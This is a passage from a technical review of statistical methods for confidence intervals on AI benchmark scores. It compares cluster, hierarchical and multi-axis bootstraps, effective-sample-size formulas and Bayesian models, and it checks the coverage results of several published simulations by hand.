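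This success partly reflects the experiment's design, because the data came from the same model and prior that the method assumes, as in the basic experiment. Bowyer and colleagues ran the same checks as for independent questions, drawing the overall accuracies from other distributions or fixing them at single values, while the method kept its uniform prior. The grouped Bayesian interval stayed close to its nominal coverage, and the other methods still performed poorly on small data sets.

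These checks changed only the distribution of $\theta$. They still drew $d$ from the Gamma distribution that the method assumes, and the group accuracies still followed a Beta distribution. The Gamma prior on $d$ strongly favours high correlations. It gives a probability of only 5 percent to values below 0.25 and about 0.01 percent to values below 0.1, so 10,000 draws would include about one below 0.1. This prior suits GAIA and FRAMES, but the standard errors for RACE-H imply a correlation of roughly 0.09, and Indeed's simulation has 0.025. For data like these, a few draws could carry most of the weight in the sample, and the published tests don't establish the interval's coverage. An evaluator who expects low correlations should use a broader prior for $d$ and test the method again with $d$ fixed at several values.

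Anglin tested a non-Bayesian method from survey statistics that is tailored to grouped data of this kind, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of none readily available. The method divides the sample size by the estimated design effect, reduces it further to allow for the small number of groups, and puts the result into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull version covered the true value 93.0 percent of the time with the design effect alone and 94.7 percent with both adjustments.

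## The DigiWorld simulation, step by step

D'Oro and colleagues tested the confidence interval they recommend for DigiWorld on a simulated version of the benchmark. The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios, configurations and rollouts. It covered the true score 95 percent of the time, while the interval from a bootstrap that resampled only rollouts covered it 17 percent of the time. The variance formula for grouped rollouts predicts coverage roughly that low. It also suggests that the simulation step that adds configurations raised coverage mostly for the wrong reason.

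### The simulated benchmark

Each repetition has 15 apps with eight scenarios each, while the real DigiWorld has about 26 scenarios per app. Every scenario comes in 27 configurations, one for each combination of three environmental axes (such as data, visual theme and starting screen) with three values each. The simulated agent attempts every configuration three times, which makes 81 rollouts per scenario and 9,720 per benchmark.

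D'Oro and colleagues took the average success rates of the 15 apps from a mid-range model's real results. The rates run from 0.16 to 0.62, with a mean of 0.41. The score is the plain average of the 15 app averages, and the bootstrap never resamples the apps, which the target treats as fixed. As the paper describes it, one replicate of the full bootstrap works like this:

1. In each app, draw eight scenarios with replacement from the eight in the data.
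2. In each drawn scenario, draw three values with replacement on each axis, and take the 27 configurations where the drawn values meet.
3. In each of those configurations, draw three rollouts with replacement from the three in the data.
4. Average the outcomes into app scores, and the app scores into a new benchmark score.

The interval is the middle 95 percent of 500 such scores. The study ran 200 repetitions and compared five methods: a Wald interval and four bootstraps that build on one another by adding levels of resampling. The paper's text gives coverage figures for three of the bootstraps.

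### Where 0.25 and 0.05 come from

The simulation also needs to know how much true success rates differ between scenarios and between configurations. Observed rates also vary by chance, so the standard correction subtracts that part:

$$\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 - \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of rollouts behind each observed rate. D'Oro and colleagues describe a correction of this kind for both levels, but neither of their results follows from the numbers they report.

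The observed standard deviation of scenario success rates within an app was about 0.39, with each rate averaged over about 57 rollouts. At a mean success rate of 0.41, rollout noise accounts for at most 0.24/57, or 0.004, of the observed variance of 0.152. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of 0.38. The paper calls the raw value "only slightly inflated" by rollout noise but gives a corrected value of 0.25, which would be about right if each rate were averaged over only three rollouts. With the paper's stated budget of 20 rollouts per scenario, the corrected value would still be 0.37.

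For configurations, the observed standard deviation was about 0.19 and the expected rollout noise about 0.28. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives a negative number, so it can't produce the reported 0.05. The 0.28 is probably too high. It matches a calculation that assumes every configuration has the overall success rate of 0.41, but outcomes vary much less in a scenario that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If scenarios differ with a standard deviation of 0.38, the expected noise falls to between 0.16 and 0.18, just under the observed 0.19. The configurations would then have a true standard deviation of very roughly 0.1.

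So the simulated scenarios are probably more alike than the real ones, which makes the test easier for a method that ignores differences between scenarios. If anything, the reported results understate how badly rollout-only resampling fails.

### The ladder

The Monte Carlo standard errors in this table follow from the 200 repetitions; the paper doesn't report them.

| Levels resampled | Coverage | Monte Carlo standard error (points) |
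|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% | 2.7 |
| Rollouts and configuration axes | 56% | 3.5 |
| Rollouts, configuration axes and scenarios | 95% | 1.5 |

The differences between the rungs are far too large to be due to chance, but the individual figures are less exact. In a 2026 talk on the work, D'Oro gave the coverage of rollout-only intervals as "17% or 20%", and the simulation isn't precise enough to distinguish between the two.

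The paper doesn't define the true score it uses to measure coverage, but the 17 percent coverage on the lowest rung implies that this score is defined over all the scenarios the simulation could have drawn. If it were the agent's expected score on just the scenarios and configurations drawn in each repetition, only the rollouts would be random, and resampling them should give about 89 percent coverage.

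### Checking the lowest rung by hand

The following check is an approximation that doesn't appear in the paper. It treats the score as roughly normal and ignores the clipping of success rates at 0 and 1. The variance of one app's average is then

$$\frac{0.25^2}{8} + \frac{0.05^2}{8 \times 27} + \frac{0.16}{8 \times 27 \times 3},$$

where 0.16 is the average of $p(1-p)$ across the simulated configurations.

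| Source | Variance of an app's average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.0078 | 96.8% |
| Rollouts | 0.0002 | 3.1% |
| Configurations | 0.00001 | 0.1% |

The total variance is 0.0081. Averaging over 15 apps divides it by 15, so the benchmark score's true standard error is 2.3 percentage points.

A bootstrap that resamples only rollouts can estimate only the variance in the rollout row, and underestimates even that. With three rollouts per configuration, the estimated variance is on average a third too small, for the same reason as in MathArena's plug-in method. The bootstrap's standard error is therefore about 0.33 points, a seventh of the true one, and the coverage rule for a wrong standard error gives 22 percent coverage. If the bootstrap estimated the rollout variance correctly, coverage would be 27 percent.

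The reported 17 percent is a little lower than both predictions, within two Monte Carlo standard errors of 22 percent but more than three from 27 percent. Clipping could shift the predictions by a few points, particularly if the program uses the unclipped app rates as the truth. With the scenario spread of 0.38 that the calibration data imply, the same arithmetic gives about 10 percent.

Rollout-only resampling does slightly worse than the naive Wald interval that pools all 9,720 rollouts. That interval would have a standard error of 0.5 points and cover about 33 percent of the time. Its variance formula includes the differences between scenarios once, whereas the rollout-only bootstrap leaves them out because it keeps every scenario in every replicate.

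### Why adding configurations helps so much

Real differences between configurations make up about 0.1 percent of the variance, so including them correctly should barely change the interval. If a method estimated the rollout variance correctly and then added the true configuration variance, its coverage would rise only from 26.8 to 27.4 percent. In the simulation, however, resampling configurations raised coverage from 17 to 56 percent.

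Most of this rise probably comes from rollout noise that the bootstrap counts more than once. The average of three rollouts in a configuration is partly luck, so 27 configurations with identical true success rates will have different averages. When the bootstrap resamples configurations, it treats those differences as uncertainty about the environment. It then resamples the rollouts, which adds the rollout noise again.

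Resampling along three separate axes makes the effect much larger. Drawing three themes with replacement from three often leaves one out and repeats another. A configuration stays in the replicate only if its theme, data and starting screen are all drawn, which has a probability of $(19/27)^3$, or about 35 percent. A replicate therefore contains, on average, only nine or ten of the 27 configurations, some of them many times. Its mean varies much more than the mean of 27 separate configurations should.

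We can work out how much more. Let $w$ be the number of times that the bootstrap draws a given value on one axis. Its mean is 1, and its mean square is $2 - 1/3 = 5/3$. A configuration's weight is the product of three independent counts, so the weight has a variance of

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{3}\right)^3 - 1 = \tfrac{98}{27} \approx 3.6.$$

Axis resampling multiplies the variance from pure noise by this same factor, when the correct factor is 1. Drawing 27 configurations from a single list, ignoring the axes, would give a factor of 26/27. Resampling the rollouts inside each configuration adds another 2/3 to the axis-resampling factor, so the interval on the middle rung includes about 4.3 times the real rollout variance.

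That is enough to explain the result. The approximation predicts 53 percent coverage for the middle rung, against the reported 56. If we set the configuration differences to zero and keep everything else the same, it still predicts 52 percent. It therefore predicts nearly all of the improvement even for a benchmark whose themes, data and starting screens make no difference to the agent.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, described this inflation for tables such as film ratings, where every rating belongs to both a customer and a film. Resampling customers and films separately counts the leftover noise about three times in a large table. For a table with three rows and three columns, the exact multiplier is $(5/3)^2 - 1 = 16/9$. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the analysis to more factors and found a multiplier of about 7 for three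 factors with many levels each. The multiplier in the DigiWorld simulation is lower, at 3.6, because each axis has only three values.

Both papers nevertheless recommend this kind of resampling for their own data. In the Netflix ratings that Owen analysed, the average rating is for a film with tens of thousands of other ratings, so differences between films dominate the uncertainty and the repeated noise hardly matters. The equivalent in DigiWorld would be a theme that made the agent better or worse in every configuration that used it. The simulation's calibration includes no such effect, only one small standard deviation for configurations within a scenario. Rollout noise contributes about twenty times as much to the variance of the score as these configuration differences do, so the repeated noise far exceeds the variation the resampling was supposed to measure.

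### The appendix: full coverage from very wide intervals

An appendix reports a second set of simulations with ten scenarios per app and the same 27 configurations and three rollouts. In one condition, the scenarios and configurations within an app don't differ. In the other, they differ mildly, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.03.

| Condition | Levels resampled | Coverage | Interval width |
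|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | Scenarios, configurations, rollouts | 100% | 0.061 |
| No differences | Scenarios, configurations | 100% | 0.046 |
| No differences | Scenarios, rollouts | 100% | 0.024 |
| No differences | Rollouts | 86% | 0.013 |
| Mild differences | Scenarios, configurations, rollouts | 100% | 0.065 |
| Mild differences | Rollouts | 60% | 0.013 |

D'Oro and colleagues don't state how many repetitions this table is based on. They give 200 for the ladder, but it isn't clear that the same number applies here, and figures of 86 and 60 percent are possible with either 50 or 200 repetitions. The Monte Carlo standard error of the 60 percent figure would be 3.5 points with 200 repetitions and 6.9 with 50. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the study of automated code auditing mentioned earlier, does state the number for its own coverage simulation. It used 400 repetitions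 of 600 resamples each, with a standard error of about 1.1 points near 95 percent coverage and 2.0 points in its worst case.

The two rollout-only results agree with the approximation. When nothing differs, this bootstrap's only fault is estimating the rollout variance a third too low, so the approximation predicts 89 percent coverage, and the reported figure is 86 percent. With mild differences, the reported coverage is 60 percent, and the approximation predicts between 57 and 61 percent, depending on the apps' average success rates, which the table doesn't give.

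The full bootstrap over-covers at 100 percent, and the interval widths show by how much. With no differences between scenarios or configurations, rollout noise is the only source of error, so we can compare the four widths with the noise that each version includes. The steps described in the paper, with separate draws inside every scenario and configuration, don't reproduce the published widths. If we scale the predictions to match the full bootstrap's 0.061, the other three rows should have widths of 0.057, 0.033 and 0.022, well above the published 0.046, 0.024 and 0.013.

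A slightly different procedure fits all four. Suppose the program draws one set of scenario numbers, one set of values per axis and one set of rollout numbers for each app, and applies them to the whole app at once. This is a natural way to resample an array in code. Every level then multiplies the noise in the same way as the axes do. The multiplier is $(2 - 1/10) = 1.9$ for ten scenarios, $5/3$ for each axis and $5/3$ for the rollouts, and we subtract 1 from the product:

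| Levels resampled | Noise variance counted | Predicted width | Published width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.67 times | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Scenarios, rollouts | 2.17 times | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Scenarios, configurations | 7.80 times | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Scenarios, configurations, rollouts | 13.66 times | 0.061 (sets the scale) | 0.061 |

With one scale for the whole column, the other three predictions match the published widths to the third decimal place. The appendix simulation seems very likely to have resampled this way, even though the paper describes nested draws. A correctly sized interval in this condition would be about 0.017 wide. The full bootstrap's interval is 3.7 times as wide and extends more than seven standard errors to each side of the score, so it would practically never miss, even over many repetitions. With mild differences, the correct width is about 0.030, and the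 bootstrap's is 0.065.

The same excess weakens another check in the appendix. D'Oro and colleagues varied the number of replicates from 100 to 2,000 and found that the full bootstrap covered the truth 100 percent of the time at every setting. Intervals this wide would do so even if their endpoints were quite erratic, so coverage is not a sensitive test. The interval widths are better evidence, and they changed by less than 0.001 beyond 300 replicates.

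### Which of the paper's claims hold up

The simulation strongly supports the warning against ignoring scenarios. D'Oro and colleagues write that intervals which treat outcomes as independent can miss the true value more than half the time on realistic benchmarks. The ladder's rollout-only intervals missed it 83 percent of the time. Simple arithmetic gives a similar rate, and the likely error in the calibration makes the real problem worse. At the appendix's milder settings, the intervals missed 40 percent of the time, so whether they miss more than half the time depends on how much the scenarios differ.

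The paper also concludes that every resampling level is necessary and that each one "captures genuine uncertainty that simpler methods miss". For configurations, this doesn't follow. The ladder adds them before scenarios, when the interval is much too narrow and any extra width looks like an improvement. We can apply the approximation to the same bootstraps in a different order, using the nested draws that the paper describes:

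| Order | Lowest rung | Middle rung | Top rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, then configurations, then scenarios | 22% | 53% | 95% |
| Rollouts, then scenarios, then configurations | 22% | 94% | 95% |

In the second order, adding scenarios accounts for nearly all of the increase in coverage, and adding configurations contributes about one point. If the ladder's program instead made one set of draws per app, as the appendix's seems to have done, the first order would give 22, 63 and 97 percent. The published 17, 56 and 95 fit the nested version somewhat better, though 200 repetitions are too few to be sure.

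Even the top rung's 95 percent coverage is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel at these settings. Resampling eight scenarios underestimates the variance between them by one eighth on average, about 0.0010 per app, and the repeated rollout noise adds back about 0.0011. The errors no longer cancel when scenarios are more alike, as in the appendix, where the same kind of bootstrap gives intervals at least twice as wide as they should be.

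D'Oro and colleagues call the full hierarchy "the only variant to reach the nominal level". This is true of the bootstraps whose results they report, but those do not include the simplest alternative, which resamples whole scenarios and keeps all 81 rollouts in each. Under the approximation, its only fault is that it underestimates the variance by an eighth, so it should cover about 93 percent of the time. A method with that coverage would still score 95 percent or more in about one in five studies of 200 repetitions. Multiplying the scenario bootstrap's variance by 8/7 would bring its predicted coverage to 95 percent without resampling configurations or rollouts.

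## Resampling only scenarios, or every level

A bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios removes most of the naive interval's under-coverage. Some evaluators also resample the rollouts inside each scenario, as D'Oro and colleagues do for DigiWorld. This extra step can only widen the interval. In a simulation by Indeed, it made a well-calibrated interval 31 percent wider than necessary. In a simulation by Anglin, it raised coverage from about 92 to 95 percent. A short variance calculation explains most of the difference between the two results.

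### Two algorithms

```
repeat B times:
    draw S scenarios with replacement from the S in the data
    for each drawn scenario:
        cluster bootstrap:       keep its m outcomes unchanged
        hierarchical bootstrap:  draw m outcomes with replacement
                                 from its m outcomes
    record the average of all S × m outcomes

interval = middle 95 percent of the B recorded averages
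```

Statisticians also call the hierarchical version the two-stage or two-level bootstrap. Engineers at Indeed tested it partly because keeping the agent's rollouts fixed might seem to leave out the randomness in its actions. They rejected that intuition after seeing the results.

Field and Welsh did much of the early analysis of both methods in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data* (2007). According to Indeed's summary of their findings, the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance when there were few groups, and the two-stage bootstrap had "excess variation".

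### How much variance each method includes

As before, $S$ scenarios have $m$ rollouts each, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of their true success rates. Write $\omega$ for the average variance of a single rollout within a scenario, $\text{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]$. The score's true variance is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{S}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\omega}{m}\right).$$

A replicate of the cluster bootstrap averages $S$ draws from the observed scenario averages $\hat{p}_s$. Its variance, given the data, is

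$$V_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(\hat{p}_s - \hat{p})^2, \qquad \text{E}[V_{\text{cluster}}] = \frac{S-1}{S}\,\text{Var}(\hat{p}).$$

The factor $(S-1)/S$ appears because the formula uses deviations from the observed mean, which is usually closer to the data than the true mean is. On average, the variance is 20 percent too small with five scenarios and 1 percent with 100.

The hierarchical bootstrap has this variance plus the variance from redrawing the rollouts. Within one scenario, the redrawn average has variance $\hat{p}_s(1-\hat{p}_s)/m$, which is $(m-1)/m$ times the true $p_s(1-p_s)/m$ on average. Altogether,

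$$\text{E}[V_{\text{hier}}] = \frac{S-1}{S}\,\text{Var}(\hat{p}) + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\omega}{Sm}.$$

The last term counts the rollout noise a second time, as in the DigiWorld simulation. For example, if every scenario has a true success rate of 0.5 and five rollouts, the observed pass rates vary between scenarios only by chance, with a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05. Resampling whole scenarios already includes this variance. Redrawing the rollouts adds another 0.04, so the hierarchical bootstrap's variance is about 1.8 times the true one.

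Dividing by the true variance gives a ratio that depends only on the number of scenarios, the number of rollouts and the intraclass correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{\text{E}[V_{\text{hier}}]}{\text{Var}(\hat{p})} = \frac{S-1}{S} + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to a benchmark with many scenarios, where cluster bootstrap intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The coverage figures come from the earlier rule for a wrong standard error.

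| Correlation | Extra width, 5 rollouts | Coverage, 5 rollouts | Extra width, 30 rollouts | Coverage, 30 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 99.1% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.025 | 31% | 99.0% | 24% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 98.4% | 11% | 97.0% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 97.5% | 4% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 96.3% | 2% | 95.3% |

With many scenarios, resampling both scenarios and rollouts can at most double the estimated variance, so the interval is at most about 41 percent too wide. The excess is small when scenarios differ a lot, because rollout noise is then a small part of the total variance.

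In *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling*, Pons (2007) derives both variances for groups sampled from a large population. Pons's two-stage version draws one fewer outcome from each group than the group contains. This cancels the factor $(m-1)/m$, so the method adds the full within-group variance a second time. Pons calls the result "unsuitable".

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) give a second derivation in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, which studies systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. One of their measures is the false rejection rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects, and the groups are people. They find the same factor of $(G-1)/G$ for $G$ people, and suggest removing it by either drawing $G-1$ people in each replicate or stretching the replicates' deviations by $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$. They also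 warn of excess variation in the two-level bootstrap, which slightly over-covered at rejection rates of 1 and 10 percent in their simulations with 50 people and five photographs each.

Redrawing outcomes causes a different problem when an analyst wants an interval for the correlation itself. A replicate can contain the same outcome twice, and the two copies always agree. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* that this inflates the estimated correlation, especially in small groups, and they recommend the cluster bootstrap.

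### Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs

The engineers ran 2,000 trials of their simulated four-category classifier and built every interval from 5,000 bootstrap replicates. The correlation is low, about 0.025, because an input's difficulty depends only on its true category, and the model's accuracy ranges from 62 percent in the hardest category to 77 percent in the easiest.

With 200 inputs and five runs each, the cluster bootstrap covered the true accuracy 95.2 percent of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap 98.9 percent. Their mean widths were 0.0592 and 0.0776. The variance formulas predict all of these results closely:

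| Runs per input | Cluster coverage, predicted | Cluster coverage, simulated | Hierarchical coverage, predicted | Hierarchical coverage, simulated | Hierarchical width, predicted | Hierarchical width, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.078 | 0.078 |

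The over-coverage persists with more inputs. With 400 inputs and five runs each, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals covered the true value 99.3 percent of the time and were still 31 percent wider than the cluster bootstrap's. An evaluator would need about 71 percent more inputs to narrow them to the same width.

Indeed also tested a method that resamples inputs but keeps only one randomly chosen run for each. With five runs per input, its intervals contained the true value 100 percent of the time, but they were more than twice as wide as the cluster bootstrap's. The replicates vary as much as a score based on one run per input, although the actual score averages five.

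The cluster bootstrap was slightly less accurate for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. With 100 inputs and five runs, its intervals contained the true kappa 93.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.8 percent for the hierarchical bootstrap. The BCa correction, which adjusts the interval's limits for bias and skewness, raised the cluster bootstrap's coverage to 94.2 percent. That gain is within the Monte Carlo error, but the engineers saw similar small gains at every number of inputs they tried.

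A correlation of 0.025 is close to the worst case for the hierarchical bootstrap. On real questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Indeed measured how much five models gained from writing out their reasoning. Across models and subjects, the correlation of these gains between repeated runs ranged from about 0 to 0.89. With five runs, the formula gives a hierarchical interval about 34 percent wider than the cluster interval when the correlation is near 0, and about 1 percent wider when it is 0.89.

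### Anglin's simulation with 5 to 50 people

Anglin simulates a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each, in which some people's writing is easier for a model to classify than others'. Each person's rate of correct classification is drawn from a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the correlation between results on the same person's texts about 0.1. Anglin draws samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. For each number of people, Anglin draws 1,000 samples and computes bootstrap intervals from 1,000 replicates each.

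Anglin regularizes some of the bootstraps by adding an imaginary person with one correctly and one incorrectly classified text before resampling. This is the grouped version of the imaginary pass and failure that Anglin adds in the bootstrap for independent texts.

With about 30 texts per person, unadjusted intervals had only about 65 percent coverage. The ordinary cluster bootstrap never reached 95 percent in this setting, and it stayed below 90 percent with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, the regularized cluster bootstrap had 91.7 percent coverage and the regularized hierarchical bootstrap had 94.7 percent. The Monte Carlo standard errors are below 1 point, so this 3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

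With about three texts per person, ignoring the grouping did much less harm. Intervals from a regularized bootstrap that resampled individual texts covered the true value about 92 percent of the time on average, as the design effect predicts. Coverage was close to 95 percent for the regularized cluster bootstrap and consistently above 95 percent for the regularized hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin therefore recommends the regularized cluster bootstrap for groups this small. For larger groups, Anglin prefers an adjusted formula where one exists and the regularized hierarchical bootstrap for measures such as F1 that have no simple formula.

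Anglin also tried drawing 1,200 texts at random from the whole population without first choosing people. Unadjusted intervals then covered the true value about 95 percent of the time, because drawing one text did not make others by the same person more likely to be included.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in the share of the score's variance that comes from noise within groups, which determines how much the hierarchical bootstrap over-counts. Zhou and colleagues provide a third case, with 99 programming problems and five runs each. The hierarchical bootstrap covered the population mean in 94.9 to 95.6 percent of their simulated data sets. The variance formula gives the table's noise shares, the extra widths for Anglin's simulation, and the correlations for Zhou and colleagues' simulation.

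| Simulation | Correlation | Share of variance from within-group noise | Extra width of hierarchical interval | Cluster coverage | Hierarchical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed, 200 inputs, 5 runs | 0.025 | 89% | 31% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Anglin, 20 people, about 3 texts | 0.11 | 73% | 23% | about 95% | above 95% |
| Anglin, 20 people, about 30 texts | 0.11 | 21% | 10% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
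| Zhou and colleagues, 99 problems, 5 runs | 0.6 to 0.96 | 1–12% | 0.3–4.8% | 93.5–94.8% | 94.9–95.6% |

Coverage also depends on the number of groups. With 20 people and normally distributed group averages, cluster bootstrap intervals would cover the true value about 93 percent of the time, as would intervals based on clustered standard errors. With Indeed's 200 inputs, coverage falls short of the nominal level by only a fraction of a percentage point.

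Skewness probably explains why the coverage of Anglin's cluster bootstrap was even lower than 93 percent. The Beta distribution puts most people close to a perfect rate, but about 5 percent of them have a rate below 0.7. About a third of the time, a sample of 20 people includes none of this 5 percent. The sample average is then likely to be too high and the spread between people too small, so the interval tends to be narrowest when the average is too high, which makes it more likely to miss the true value.

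*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds the same weakness in evaluations with a single run per input, where the cluster bootstrap is the same as the ordinary bootstrap. In simulations with 2,000 repetitions per condition, average coverage for pass-or-fail scores was 69 percent with 15 inputs and 91 percent with 100. The BCa correction gave 68 and 93 percent, so it doesn't make up for having few inputs.

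The hierarchical bootstrap's good result at 20 people is therefore partly a coincidence. It counts some noise twice, which widens the interval by 10 percent and makes up for having few people and a skewed distribution. This compensation can't be relied on for other benchmarks. With 20 scenarios, 81 rollouts each and a correlation of 0.25, the hierarchical interval would be only about 2 percent wider than the cluster interval, and the shortfall from having few scenarios would remain. Zhou and colleagues use the hierarchical version for their own results, arguing that its slight extra width roughly offsets the cluster bootstrap's narrowness. That is reasonable for their data, because they checked it by simulation at the correlations they observed.

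Anglin's imaginary person also becomes less effective as groups grow. If an agent passes all 50 rollouts in each of 20 scenarios, both ordinary bootstraps give an interval of zero width at 100 percent. The equivalent here is an imaginary scenario with one pass and one failure, which brings the cluster bootstrap's lower limit down only to 99.7 percent because it adds just two outcomes to 1,000. That limit is far too optimistic if the target is the population of scenarios. Even if an agent always fails one scenario in ten, there is a 12 percent chance that a sample of 20 includes none of those scenarios. In a version Anglin didn't test, the program would average the scenario averages instead of pooling all the outcomes. The imaginary scenario would then count as much as a real one, and the lower limit would be about 93 percent.

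### Resampling both levels without double counting

A bootstrap can resample at both levels and still count the noise only once. Tho, Chambers and Welsh (2025) do this for continuous outcomes in *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data*. Their method splits each outcome into a group effect and a residual. It then rescales the group effects so that their variance matches the estimated true variance between groups, which excludes the noise. Resampling the residuals then adds the noise once.

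In Indeed's simulation, for example, the variance is 0.046 for the averages of five runs but only 0.005 for the true rates. A method of this kind would shrink each input's deviation from the mean to about a third of its size before adding run-to-run noise.

Tho and colleagues simulated 100 groups of varying size, and the intervals from their new method had close to 95 percent coverage for every parameter. The ordinary cluster bootstrap also did reasonably well when outcomes within a group were independent. The new method helped mainly when successive measurements of the same group resembled each other, as with repeated visits by a patient. Separate rollouts from a freshly reset environment shouldn't be correlated in this way. The method would also need changes to handle pass-or-fail outcomes.

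### Effective sample size

An evaluator can also keep the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula and divide the number of outcomes by the design effect, which gives the effective sample size. For $n$ outcomes in $S$ groups of size $m$, with an estimated correlation of $\hat\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat{p})} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}, \qquad n^*_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{eff}}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{S-1}}\right)^2.$$

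$t_{S-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. It allows for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from few groups. Anglin takes the method from the survey statisticians Korn and Graubard, with a later modification by Dean and Pagano.

Suppose 20 people each have 30 texts, with an observed rate of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.11. The design effect is about 4.2, so the 600 texts have an effective sample size of 142. Using the t multiplier for 20 people, 2.09, reduces this to 125. With $n = 125$, the Wilson interval runs from 83.5 to 94.1 percent. If all 600 texts were treated as independent, it would run from 87.3 to 92.2 percent. The t correction matters most when there are few groups, and with five people it halves the effective sample size.

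In Anglin's simulations, both adjusted formulas with the t correction had close to 95 percent coverage with either 3 or 30 texts per person. The adjusted Wald interval still under-covered with three texts per person, so correcting the sample size in a poor formula isn't enough. When the correlation was below 0.09, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were about 2 percentage points wider on each side than those from the adjusted formulas.

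The formula also helps with planning. For 400 texts at a correlation of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 points on each side if 40 people write ten texts each, and 9.3 points if eight people write 50 each.

The calculation is undefined for a perfect score, because the observed rate and the estimated variance then give zero divided by zero. Fogliato and colleagues solve this by using the number of groups as the minimum effective sample size, because each group would provide one independent result even if all its outcomes were copies of each other. For the agent that passed all 50 rollouts in 20 scenarios, this gives an effective sample size of 20 and a Wilson interval from 84 to 100 percent.

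In their simulations with 50 people, the adjusted Wilson interval had close to nominal coverage, even at a false rejection rate of 0.1 percent, where the bootstrap intervals often had zero width and severely under-covered. They therefore recommend it. But when they drew samples of 50 people from a large collection of real police photographs, every method they tried under-covered at a false rejection rate of 1 percent, including the adjusted Wilson interval. They suggest that different people's photographs may share a camera, lighting or background, which would make the groups dependent. The true rate was also an estimate.

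A formula like this applies only to averages of pass-or-fail outcomes. Other scores need their own derivations, such as those Milletarì and Kundu give for pass@k and for the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Partly for this reason, Indeed prefers the bootstrap, although its cluster bootstrap and normal approximation performed almost identically for plain accuracy.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

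A hierarchical Bayesian model describes the scenarios and the rollouts together. A common version for pass-or-fail data is

$$y_s \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_s), \qquad \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \mu + u_s, \qquad u_s \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $y_s$ is the number of passes in scenario $s$. The analyst chooses priors for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and a program draws many pairs of values that are plausible given the data. For each pair, it computes the average success rate over all possible scenarios. The middle 95 percent of these averages is the interval. It accounts for uncertainty about $\sigma$, the spread between scenarios, which is why such a model can work with few scenarios. The price is that the prior for $\sigma$ then has a strong influence on the width.

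Converting $\mu$ directly into a success rate gives the rate for a typical scenario rather than the expected score, which is the average over all scenarios. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, the typical scenario has a success rate of 88 percent, but the average is 81 percent because the hard scenarios lower it. On a large benchmark, a narrow interval around 88 percent would nearly always miss the expected score.

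*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares a hierarchical model with the bootstrap for scores that combine several tasks. The hierarchical model can use prior information to stabilize the estimate for a task with few questions, and it can include correlations between tasks or between the models being tested. But prior knowledge about a tested model's performance is hard to express as a distribution, and the computation is more difficult than for the bootstrap.

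A paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML argues that hierarchical models are better than the cluster bootstrap for AI evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. It also checks how the agent benchmark results change with less data. On that benchmark, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates, and their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

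This is evidence about stability rather than coverage, because the paper's abstract reports bias and sensitivity to the amount of data but no coverage rates against a known true value. A stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since a model with a strong prior changes little when data are removed, even if the prior is wrong. A sample average also normally moves when the sample shrinks, and a good interval widens to allow for this. The comparison would test the intervals better if it included simulated benchmarks with known true values.

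The grouped Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues tested had good coverage against a known truth in simulations that drew the correlation from the method's own prior. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports a small coverage test of a different hierarchical model, which estimates the average quality of a language model's answers from feedback left by a small and possibly unrepresentative group of users. In 50 simulated data sets with a true quality of 0.625, the model's 95 percent credible interval contained the true value every time.

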